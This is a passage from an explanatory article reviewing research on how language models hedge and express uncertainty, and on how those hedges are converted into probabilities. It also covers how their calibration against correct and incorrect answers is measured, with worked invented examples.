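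Hedges in the journal *Science* were already becoming less frequent between 1997 and 2021, according to a count by Yao and colleagues of 2,652 articles, cited by Thelwall (2026) in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* Thelwall also had an OpenAI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section. Abstracts may therefore be a poor place to look for researchers' caution, whether a person or a model wrote them.

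Medical notes allow a closer comparison, because the model and the person are writing about the same patient. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied notes that software drafts from the conversation in a consultation and the clinician then edits. Across 62,811 sections of notes from University of California clinics, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges from the passages they reworded and added 10,381, which seems to suggest that the drafts had too few.

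However, the reworded passages also became 43% longer. Using the average lengths that Zhou, Guo and colleagues report, the rate went from about 29 hedges per 1,000 words to about 30. In the passages that clinicians added from scratch, it was about 31. By this measure, the software and the clinicians hedged almost equally often, at least in the parts of the drafts that clinicians chose to reword. (The rates are much higher than those for the essays because the researchers searched for 536 terms. These include "or" and "if", and even "definitely".)

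Three reviewers had labelled each term on the list as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. Among the sections where clinicians edited terms that affect certainty, 3,440 became less certain, 2,516 became more certain, and in 612 the changes cancelled out. So the clinicians found the drafts too confident more often than too cautious. Their most common substitution, made 71 times, was to replace "likely" with "possibly", which weakens the claim but leaves the number of hedges unchanged.

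### The same rate with opposite placement

A count also ignores which claims carry the hedges. Here are two invented texts about Paris:

> **Text A.** Paris is the capital of France. The Seine flows through it. The Eiffel Tower perhaps opened in 1899. It is possibly 350 metres tall.

> **Text B.** Paris is perhaps the capital of France. The Seine possibly flows through it. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. It is 350 metres tall.

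The first two claims in each text are true. The last two are false, since the tower opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall. Both texts contain the same 24 words, two of which are hedges, so both have a rate of 83 hedges per 1,000 words, and the percentage difference and log-likelihood score are both zero.

| | Plain claims correct | Hedged claims correct | Errors a reader finds by checking the hedged claims |
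|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 |
| Text B | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

The hedges in Text A point the reader to its errors, while those in Text B are attached to true claims, such as that Paris is in France. To tell such texts apart, a researcher has to know which claims are true, and the frequency studies did not record that. They could hardly have done so for essays about fox hunting, because many of the claims are opinions.

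## Converting a hedge into a degree of confidence

Even when researchers know which claims are true, their assessment of a hedge depends on the probability readers take it to mean. The invented model's hedged answers were right 40% of the time, so its hedge overstates the chance of being right by 10 percentage points if readers take it to mean 50%, and by 30 if they take it to mean 70%. Researchers therefore need a mapping, a rule that assigns each hedge a probability. Ulmer and colleagues note that researchers either choose the mapping themselves or take it from surveys of human readers.

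### Sherman Kent's table of odds

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his staff had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

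Kent and a colleague responded with a table. "Almost certain" meant 93% (give or take 6 points), "probable" 75% (give or take 12), and "probably not" 30% (give or take 10). "Likely" and "we believe" counted as synonyms of "probable". They had first tried eleven levels but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions.

Kent gave no odds for "possible", "may", "might" and "perhaps" because he wanted analysts to keep these words for cases in which they could not estimate the odds. By his rule, a chatbot that writes "it might be Lisbon" has not expressed any degree of confidence, so nobody could call it overconfident or underconfident.

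Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. *Perception of Probability Words* (University of Illinois, 2019) describes a later survey of 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's table but still interpreted the phrases in their own way.

### What readers take the words to mean

The Illinois page also reports a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider in which 123 people, mostly undergraduates, put a percentage on each of 17 phrases. According to the *Perception of Probability Words Dataset*, the phrases all described the chance of rain the next day. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist, ran a much larger online quiz and announced the results in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026). Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the averages and ranges of the answers from the quiz's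 5,174 participants.

| Phrase | Kent's range | Illinois median (middle half of answers) | Kucharski mean (middle 80% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95% (90–98%) | 94% (90–99%) |
| Likely | 63–87% | 70% (65–75%) | 73% (60–85%) |
| We believe | 63–87% | 75% (65–85%) | Not included |
| Realistic possibility | Not included | Not included | 57% (25–80%) |
| Might happen | No odds | Not included | 40% (15–60%) |
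| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% (10–30%) | 19% (5–30%) |

The averages for "almost certain", "likely" and "unlikely" are nearly the same in both surveys. Mosteller and Youtz found similar agreement earlier, in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990). They collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, so they were hopeful that people could agree on standard meanings.

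They also found that modifiers such as "very" roughly halve a phrase's distance from 0% or 100%. This rule works well on Kucharski's data, collected more than 30 years later. "Likely" averages 72.6%, so "highly likely" should average about 86%, and it actually averages 85.3%. "Unlikely" averages 19%, so "highly unlikely" should average 9.5%, and it actually averages 9.2%.

"Possible" was the exception. Ulmer and colleagues give its average as 42%, with readings from 17% to 89%. People who took Kucharski's quiz disagreed about as much over "might happen", and even more over "realistic possibility", whose official British definition is a 40–50% chance. These vaguer terms are common hedges, so researchers studying model hedging often need to convert them to probabilities, even though the conversion is least reliable for such terms.

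The most systematic summary is *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that combines 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 to find the average probability people assigned to each of 35 expressions. The averages run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. Nobody can answer below 0%, so odd or careless answers can only raise the average for "impossible". For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Most of the participants were students, and about half of the studies gave no context for the phrases.

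A stable average can hide large differences between people. Vogel and colleagues report that individual readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95% in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, by Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz. Each person's own readings tend to be more consistent. As evidence, Vogel and colleagues cite Budescu and Wallsten (1985), who tested 32 psychology students. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, also reports differences between people but adds that some studies dispute how consistent individuals are.

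The survey figures are therefore a reasonable starting point for an evaluation that averages over many readers, but a poor guide to how one particular reader will interpret one answer. Neither survey includes "I think", the most obvious chatbot hedge. Kent hoped that readers would place "we think" alongside "probably", but that reading may not carry over from a forecast of rain to a chatbot's answer about a capital city.

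### What shifts a reading

One influence is the base rate, or how common an event is. People may take "It will probably snow tomorrow" to mean a higher probability in Oslo in January than in Rome in April. Wallsten and colleagues tested this in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986). They gave students pairs of forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand, and asked professional weather forecasters to judge medical cases. The numbers people assigned to "possible" and to stronger terms rose markedly with the base rate.

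Readers may take the same hedge to express more confidence when they find the answer plausible than when it surprises them. This complicates any fixed mapping from hedges to degrees of confidence, and it is one reason to tell people who score hedges to judge only the tone.

People also tend to assign a higher probability to the same expression when the outcome is more serious. Ulmer and colleagues cite Weber and Hilton (1990), who found this effect even after allowing for base rates. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) found that people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

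One explanation is that people soften bad news, so a patient who hears "possibly" from a doctor may suspect that the doctor means "probably". If readers make the same correction for a chatbot, they will overestimate the risk whenever the model uses "possibly" for a low probability.

A phrase can also point towards an outcome or away from it. "There is some chance that it's Lisbon" and "it's not certain that it's Lisbon" could both describe a 40% chance, but the first draws attention to the possibility that the answer is right and the second to the possibility that it is wrong. Teigen (2025) calls these the two faces of probability. His review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, treats this extra meaning as part of what the words communicate, not as a flaw in them. Converting both phrases to 40% loses the difference, even though the first may encourage a reader to accept the answer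 and the second to check it.

### Printing numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent misunderstanding by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a chance above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers follow these definitions, and *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the numbers they thought the authors meant. One group could click a link to the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in brackets after each term.

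Readings agreed with the official scale 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. Participants opened the table only about one time in eight. Otherwise they had to rely on their own sense of the words, which tends to be less extreme than the IPCC's definitions. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that readers in Budescu's studies underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones.

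The scale may be part of the cause. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, including the whole range of "very likely". A reader might sensibly assume that an author who writes "likely" means something below 90%, but under the IPCC's definitions that is a misreading.

Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with the scale American intelligence agencies use, whose ranges do not overlap. They asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability each term could mean, and measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. An answer of 1–15% shares 10 points with that range, out of the 19 the two cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

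Printing the numbers in brackets beside the words roughly doubled the average overlap, from 32% to 66%. A link to the table and a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped much less. Even when they saw "5–20%", many people gave a different range.

Another approach is to base the scale on the numbers that readers already associate with each term. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. One of their methods places the boundary between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" at the number that people associate equally often with both. Their scale worked better than the IPCC's. A chatbot developer could use the same method, although some readers would still interpret the terms differently from the majority.

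### Models as readers and writers of probability words

Language models can also put numbers on probability words, and Belem and colleagues (2024) compared their readings with people's. The main difficulty, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, is that the numbers depend heavily on what the model already believes about the claim. A model asked how sure the writer of "Paris is perhaps the capital of France" sounds may give too high a number because it knows that the claim is true. Base rates affect people's readings in a similar way, but the model's bias is more harmful in an evaluation, because if the judge scores true claims as more confident, the hedges will seem to track accuracy better than they do.

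More recent studies have tested the opposite task, choosing words for a known probability. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to put a probability into words when the situation was serious or the user sounded anxious. In a larger study, *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave each of nine models 100 numbers that simulated the output of a forecasting program, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked it to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The supposed subjects of the forecasts ranged from floods and cancer to restaurants.

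GPT-5.4, the largest commercial model in the test, used the same phrase every time it was given the same numbers. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities, while the next best model scored 0.78. Six of the others were open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the study's general conclusion that models are "miscalibrated" applies mainly to small ones.

The score measures whether a model's phrases are in the right order and penalises phrases it never uses. A model that called a 40% chance "likely" and a 60% chance "very likely" could therefore get full marks without being calibrated in the usual sense. To address this, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with published ranges, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average and the other models by 24 to 41 points, and on balance the models overstated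 the probability. Telling the models the most likely value directly did not help, so the errors came from choosing the words rather than from summarising the numbers.

The models also had to describe how certain each forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. All of them kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The task was partly unfair. For a forecast of 45%, about two thirds of the numbers fell within 7 points of the average in the least certain version and within 2 points in the most certain one. Both are fairly precise, and each prompt showed only one forecast, so the models had nothing to compare it with. The penalty for unused phrases lowered the scores further, since a model that put every forecast in the right order but used only three phrases could score at most 0.65. When the researchers instead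 scored the choices against the actual spread of the forecasts, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57.

### Scoring hedges automatically

An evaluation may involve thousands of answers, too many for people to score. Yona, Aharoni and Geva used a language model as the judge. They prompted it to pick out each claim in an answer and estimate, from the wording alone, how likely the claim is to be true. Tao and colleagues reproduce the prompt, which includes worked examples. One answer that begins "I think" gets a decisiveness of 0.8, and another that combines "I'm not really sure about this" with "I think" and "may be" gets 0.6.

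A judge is likely to imitate these examples. The average reader in Kucharski's quiz gave "might happen" only 40%, so 0.6 seems high for an answer with three hedges. The researchers checked the judge's scores against the Illinois survey, but it contains few of the phrases that chatbots use.

Tao and colleagues covered more hedges. They took 200 factual questions with their answers and had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write every answer in 50 ways, from complete confidence to a refusal to reply. They picked 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences at random. Five paid workers scored each one from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded, and were told to ignore whether it was true.

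Tao and colleagues then screened the 50,000 scores. Some workers had given 100 to refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that", although the instructions told them to give 0. The researchers averaged the scores from workers who had consistently followed this instruction, at each of the five levels of confidence. They kept only scores within one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the average for their level. This left 12,762 scores, about a quarter of the total. They then dropped every sentence with fewer than three remaining scores, which left 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences.

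The screening certainly removed careless answers, but it must have removed much real disagreement too. If all the workers had scored like the reliable ones, and their scores had followed a bell curve, about 68% would have passed instead of 26%. The totals don't show how much of the difference was carelessness. Someone who sincerely took "I believe" to mean 30% could have failed for the same reason as someone clicking at random. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". The final scores therefore describe a typical reader and reveal little about how much readers differ.

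The researchers used the 1,622 sentences to test a mapper, a small language model that turns a sentence into a confidence score. They trained the mapper on sentences that had failed the screening, then compared its scores for the 1,622 sentences with the average human scores. The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. Its square root is roughly the typical error in points.

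| Method | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human scores | 50.68 | 7.1 points |
| Mapper trained on the levels requested from the models | 85.19 | 9.2 points |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a score | 183.23 | 13.5 points |
| GPT-5, with the decisiveness prompt | 278.39 | 16.7 points |

The mapper was much more accurate than GPT-5 and cost almost nothing to run, but it had the advantage of having learned from the same survey that supplied the test. The survey's instructions gave "I believe" as an example of 60 and "it might have been" as an example of 30. The mapper could pick up the workers' habits, while GPT-5 saw no examples of them. The decisiveness prompt was at a further disadvantage because it gives a refusal a score of 1, whereas the workers had to give it 0. If the comparison kept the prompt's rule, the 11 refusals in the test could alone have added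 as much as 68 to the squared error.

The test sentences also differ from ordinary chatbot answers, which are mostly plain statements. Of the 1,622 sentences, 988 express moderate confidence and only 64 express high confidence, the level that includes plain statements. The mapper's low average error is therefore weak evidence that it scores typical answers well.

A single score also hides any disagreement that remains after the screening. Suppose half of readers take "I believe" to mean 30% and half take it to mean 70%. The average is 50%, which is 10 points too high compared with the invented model's 40%, but half the readers would be 10 points too low and the other half 30 points too high.

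Some researchers therefore represent a hedge as a distribution, which records how common each reading is. Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for 16 hedging terms. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, extend this to whole sentences, where several hedges may interact. They describe each sentence with two numbers, the average reading and a measure of how closely readers agree. The second number keeps information that Tao's averages discard, but the readings behind their collection of hedges come from language models, and the amount of disagreement among models may not match that among people.

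### How far the mapping changes the result

Suppose the invented model's 20 hedged answers all used "I believe", "I think" or "might". We would judge the same 40% accuracy quite differently depending on which published figure for such phrases we used.

| Wording | Where the number comes from | Confidence | Difference from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It might have been" | Tao and colleagues' instructions to workers | 30% | 10 points too low |
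| "Might happen" | Average in Kucharski's quiz | 40% | None |
| "I believe" | Tao and colleagues' instructions to workers | 60% | 20 points too high |
| "We believe" | Median in the Illinois survey | 75% | 35 points too high |
| "I think" | Example in Yona and colleagues' prompt | 80% | 40 points too high |

Some of these differences reflect meaning, since "might" is weaker than "I think". But "I believe", "we believe" and "I think" mean nearly the same thing, and the numbers assigned to them still differ by up to 20 points. If a researcher finds that a model's hedges are 20 points overconfident, the choice of mapping may account for nearly all of that gap.

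Discrimination depends less on the choice of mapping, because every mapping in the table ranks hedged answers below plain ones, as long as plain statements are assigned more than 80% confidence. Ranking the hedges against each other can still be difficult. When Kucharski asked people whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, they split almost evenly.

Plain statements also need a number, and the choice matters more than it does for hedges because plain statements are more common. One judge might read them all as 100% confident, while another might use a lower number. In an example from Tao and colleagues, five workers gave the plain sentence "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" an average score of 78. The invented model's 80 plain answers are right 70% of the time, so they are overconfident by 30 points if read as 100% and by 8 points if read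 as 78%. Across all 100 answers, that choice changes the model's average overconfidence by about 18 points, while reading its hedges as 70% instead of 50% changes it by 4.

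## Comparing hedges with correct and incorrect answers

Once every answer has a confidence score, researchers can calculate how well the scores match the right and wrong answers. They do this in several ways, and the same hedges can do well on one measure and badly on another. The invented model's 100 answers show why. It gave 80 plain answers, of which 56 were right, and 20 hedged ones, of which 8 were right.

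### Four measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins with similar confidence, find the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of all the answers:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If readers take plain statements to mean 95% confidence and hedged ones to mean 50%, the invented model has two bins:

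ECE = 0.8 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.22

The model's confidence is therefore off by 22 percentage points on average, and the plain answers account for 20 of them. If readers took plain statements to mean 78% confidence, ECE would be only 0.08. ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, so the model could get a perfect score of zero by opening every answer with "I'm about 64% sure."

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination. The curve shows how many right and wrong answers a reader would accept at each possible confidence cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

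The invented model has 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which make 2,304 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 672 of these pairs (56 plain right answers × 12 hedged wrong ones), only the wrong answer is hedged. In another 1,440, either both answers are hedged or neither is. In the remaining 192, only the right answer is hedged.

AUROC = (672 + 1,440 ÷ 2) ÷ 2,304 ≈ 0.60

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it can't show overconfidence. It also stays low when hedges are rare, because most answers are tied at the same confidence level. Even if all 20 hedges were on wrong answers, the model's AUROC would be only 0.78.

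Yule's Y needs no mapping at all, only four counts. It compares the cases in which the wording fits (plain and right, hedged and wrong) with those in which it doesn't (plain and wrong, hedged and right):

Y = (√(56 × 12) − √(24 × 8)) ÷ (√(56 × 12) + √(24 × 8)) ≈ 0.30

A score of 0 means the wording is unrelated to correctness, and a negative score means the hedges tend to be on the right answers. This calculation counts plain statements as confident, but some researchers count only boosters as confident, which leaves them far fewer answers.

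The error rate among confident answers is 24 ÷ 80, or 30%. This is probably the most useful figure for a reader who accepts every unhedged answer, but a model can lower it by hedging almost everything.

Two more invented models, each also with 64 right answers out of 100, show how these measures can mislead. One hedges only once, on a wrong answer, while the other hedges 99 times and its only plain answer is right.

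| Measure | Original model | Hedges once | Hedges 99 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Yule's Y | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error rate among plain answers | 30% | 35% | 0% |

The two new models' hedges are nearly useless to a reader, but only AUROC shows this for both. Yule's Y gives them perfect scores because it reaches 1 whenever the plain answers are never wrong or the hedged ones are never right. The model that hedges 99 times also has the best ECE and makes no errors in its plain answers. Publishing the four counts helps readers, who can then calculate any of the measures themselves.

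### Hedging with and without a request

Tao and colleagues used their mapper, which converts wording into a confidence score, to test ten models from 2024 and 2025. All ten answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of them right. An ordinary prompt asked for an answer of at most one sentence. A second prompt added that the model should hedge precisely if it was uncertain. Here are the results for seven of the models:

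| Model | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

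With the ordinary prompt, seven of the ten models had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.55, so their wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Asking the models to hedge raised all ten scores and lifted the average from 0.56 to 0.68, but the gains varied greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.62 to 0.82, the highest score, while GPT-5 only went from 0.50 to 0.53.

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it. GPT-5 doesn't fit this very well, because prompting hardly helped. Yet when it was asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, its AUROC was 0.72, so its scores carried information about its errors that its hedges did not. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.49 for its scores and 0.82 for its hedges. How well a model does on one form of expression is therefore a poor guide to how well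 it does on the other.

Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5 hedged substantially better with both prompts when it reasoned more before answering. They compared minimal reasoning, which adds no extra tokens, with moderate reasoning, which adds about 1,000 per question. The other models that had a reasoning setting ran with it off or at its lowest level, so the table may understate how well they hedge with reasoning on.

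Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a similar benefit in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, which compares six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length. This may be because long reasoning brings up rival answers, and the final wording can then reflect how narrowly the model chose between them.

A larger study from the same group as the ten-model test found results more favourable to hedges. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. The prompt asked for brief reasoning and for confidence in both words and numbers. Scores based on the hedges were better calibrated than the stated numbers or the models' token probabilities, and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect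 ones. Reasoning helped here too, and cut the proportion of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

But another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedges in that study. Language models used as judges tend to give true claims higher confidence scores, which may have made the hedges seem to track accuracy better than they do. The mapper in the ten-model test was trained only to score wording, so it is less prone to this bias.

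Some newer models show the same weakness with an ordinary prompt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super, 142 factual questions at the end of May 2026. They asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention uncertainty. They also gave the models a second version of each question with a key detail missing.

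Across both versions, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. AUROC was 0.56 and Yule's Y is about 0.24, so these hedges were a little less informative than the invented model's. Gemma 4 hedged the largest share of its wrong answers but still left 61% of them unhedged, compared with 83% for Nemotron 3.

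Two details of the study make the models look somewhat worse than they were. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements, so some of the errors labeled "unhedged" included a mild warning. In addition, 14 of the questions came from multiple-choice exams and referred to options that the models weren't given. Excluding those 14 lowers the error rate on the complete questions from 39% to 34%.

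None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. In a test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was good at choosing phrases for known probabilities, but the test had no right or wrong answers, so it can't show whether the model hedges its own wrong answers.

### Refusals and requests for clarification

A reply such as "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so researchers have to decide how to score it. Tao and colleagues gave refusals a confidence of zero when calculating AUROC and left them out when calculating ECE.

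Suppose the invented model had refused to answer 10 of the 24 questions that it answered wrongly without a hedge. If a refusal counts as incorrect, the model's AUROC under these rules rises from 0.60 to 0.76 and its ECE falls from 0.22 to 0.14, even though its hedges are unchanged. The higher AUROC is fair as a measure of whether the model warns its readers, because a refusal is a very clear warning, but it is misleading as a measure of whether "probably" indicates how reliable an answer is.

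In the ten-model test with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, which has easier questions. It would be surprising if the model's hedges worked much better on hard questions. The higher score may instead come from the model refusing more of them, but we can't confirm this because the published AUROC combines refusals with hedges.

When a question is missing a detail, sometimes the best reply is to ask for it. Sadi and colleagues wrote incomplete versions of questions, changing one about Geronimo's tribe to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those guesses were wrong, compared with 39% of their answers to the complete questions.

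The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. They stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 guesses. The word "this" should have been enough to show that the question had no single answer, so a model could have flagged these errors without knowing anything about tribes.

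The study's two raters initially marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Because both made the same mistake, their high rate of agreement didn't reveal it. Sadi and colleagues later checked the labels and reclassified 247 replies as requests or refusals. Counting them all as errors would have raised the error rate for incomplete questions from 52% to about 68%.

The mistake could have distorted the results for hedges even more. Many detectors would label the phrase "I'm not sure" as a hedge, even in a request such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". If all 247 replies had counted as hedged errors, the share of hedged answers that were wrong would have risen from 64% to about 84%, and hedges would have seemed to predict errors very well.

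Badly formatted replies can have a similar effect. In their 80-model study, Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of confidence. The judge tended to score these replies as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the small models got a high AUROC without hedging well.

### Carrying a hedge's accuracy over to new questions

Easier questions can lower a model's ECE even when it hedges no better. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini's ECE was 0.48 on SimpleQA and 0.25 on NQ-Open, although its AUROC was lower on NQ-Open. A model that states nearly everything plainly will be less overconfident on questions it gets right more often. Its ECE on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on hard ones.

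Someone who uses one chatbot for months might avoid the mapping problem by learning its habits. If its answers were right 80% of the time when it wrote "fairly certain", they could take the phrase to mean 80%, whatever people mean by it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They define a marker's confidence as the share of answers that are correct when the model uses that marker. By this definition, the invented model's hedge has a confidence of 40%.

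The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4o, seven sets of yes/no or multiple-choice questions on subjects such as maths, medicine and law. They told the models to include exactly one epistemic marker in each answer. They worked out each marker's confidence on one set of questions, then used it to predict how often the model would be right on new questions from the same set or a different one.

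The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 18 points on a different set. When the researchers asked the models to give their confidence as a number instead, the average ECE was 17 points. So a reader could learn how often a model is right when it uses a given phrase on one kind of question, but would be misled if they relied on that for another kind. GPT-4o's phrases transferred better than most models' phrases, with an ECE of 9 points on the same set and 12 points on a different set.

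Even the 8-point figure is weak evidence that the phrases are informative, because a model that was right 70% of the time on legal questions whichever phrase it used would still score almost perfectly on new legal questions.

Much of the variation in a phrase's accuracy between question sets came from differences in difficulty. On average, the correlation between a phrase's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on the set was 0.76. We should expect this of any phrase that a model uses on both easy and hard questions, and it need not be a fault. If answers with "probably" are right 60% of the time on a hard exam and 85% on an easy one, they could still be less accurate than the model's other answers on each exam.

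The order of the phrases matters more, and it was also unstable. The correlation between the rankings on different sets averaged only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. Liu and colleagues included phrases that appeared as few as ten times, which is enough for only a rough estimate of a phrase's accuracy. But the average was still only 0.23 when they required 50 appearances and 0.21 when they required 100, so small samples can't be the whole explanation. Requiring a phrase in every answer may also contribute, because a model will then sometimes add one it would never have used otherwise.

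Liu and colleagues also criticise the models because the phrases they used hardly ever had an accuracy below 10%. That seems unfair, because a model that guesses on a yes/no question is right about half the time. If a phrase had an accuracy below 10%, the model should have given the opposite answer.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use a model's accuracy to estimate what each phrase is worth, but they compare the results with human readings. They collected the probabilities that people assign to 115 phrases, mostly from psychology studies, and prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases in their answers. When they scored the phrases as people read them, the phrases separated correct from incorrect answers better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5) in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, at least when the prompt listed the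 phrases.

The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where AUROC was 0.41. A reader who trusted its more confident answers would have done slightly worse than one who ignored the wording. Learning the values from GPT-4o's own results raised AUROC to about 0.6. A developer can make that correction, but an ordinary reader who sees "very likely" can't tell that it is needed.

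"Very likely" gets a learned value of 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for people, and "likely" gets 0 for GPT-4o. It would be a mistake to read these values as accuracy rates, because the lowest in the published comparison is exactly 0 and the highest is exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them. If so, the 0 shows only that "likely" ranked last among the phrases. Some phrases are also rare, so their positions may depend on a handful of answers.

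### The same questions in different social settings

People hedge differently with a boss than with a friend, and a prompt can put a model in similar social situations. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models 250 trivia questions from TriviaQA in nine settings. One prompt cast the model as an employee who wanted to impress the boss. Others cast it as a suspect under interrogation, a citizen at an audience with a monarch, or a parent talking to a child. A neutral prompt asked only for accurate answers. In every setting, the model could express its confidence as a percentage, through hedges or other markers, or not at all.

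The settings changed how often the models expressed confidence. With the neutral prompt, most models expressed confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. In the monarch setting, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, and often used words and numbers together despite instructions to pick one.

How well the markers matched correctness varied just as widely. Ulmer and colleagues measured this with Yule's Y, and the scores ranged from perfect use of the markers to reversed use, with boosters on wrong answers and hedges on right ones. Every setting used the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the differences.

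The extreme scores are less reliable than they look because a single hedge can push Yule's Y to 1 or −1, as it did for the invented model that hedged once. There may also have been very few hedged errors in any one setting. The newer models that Sadi and colleagues tested got only 18% of the complete TriviaQA questions wrong, which would be about 45 out of 250, and some of those answers would have had a percentage or no marker instead of a hedge.

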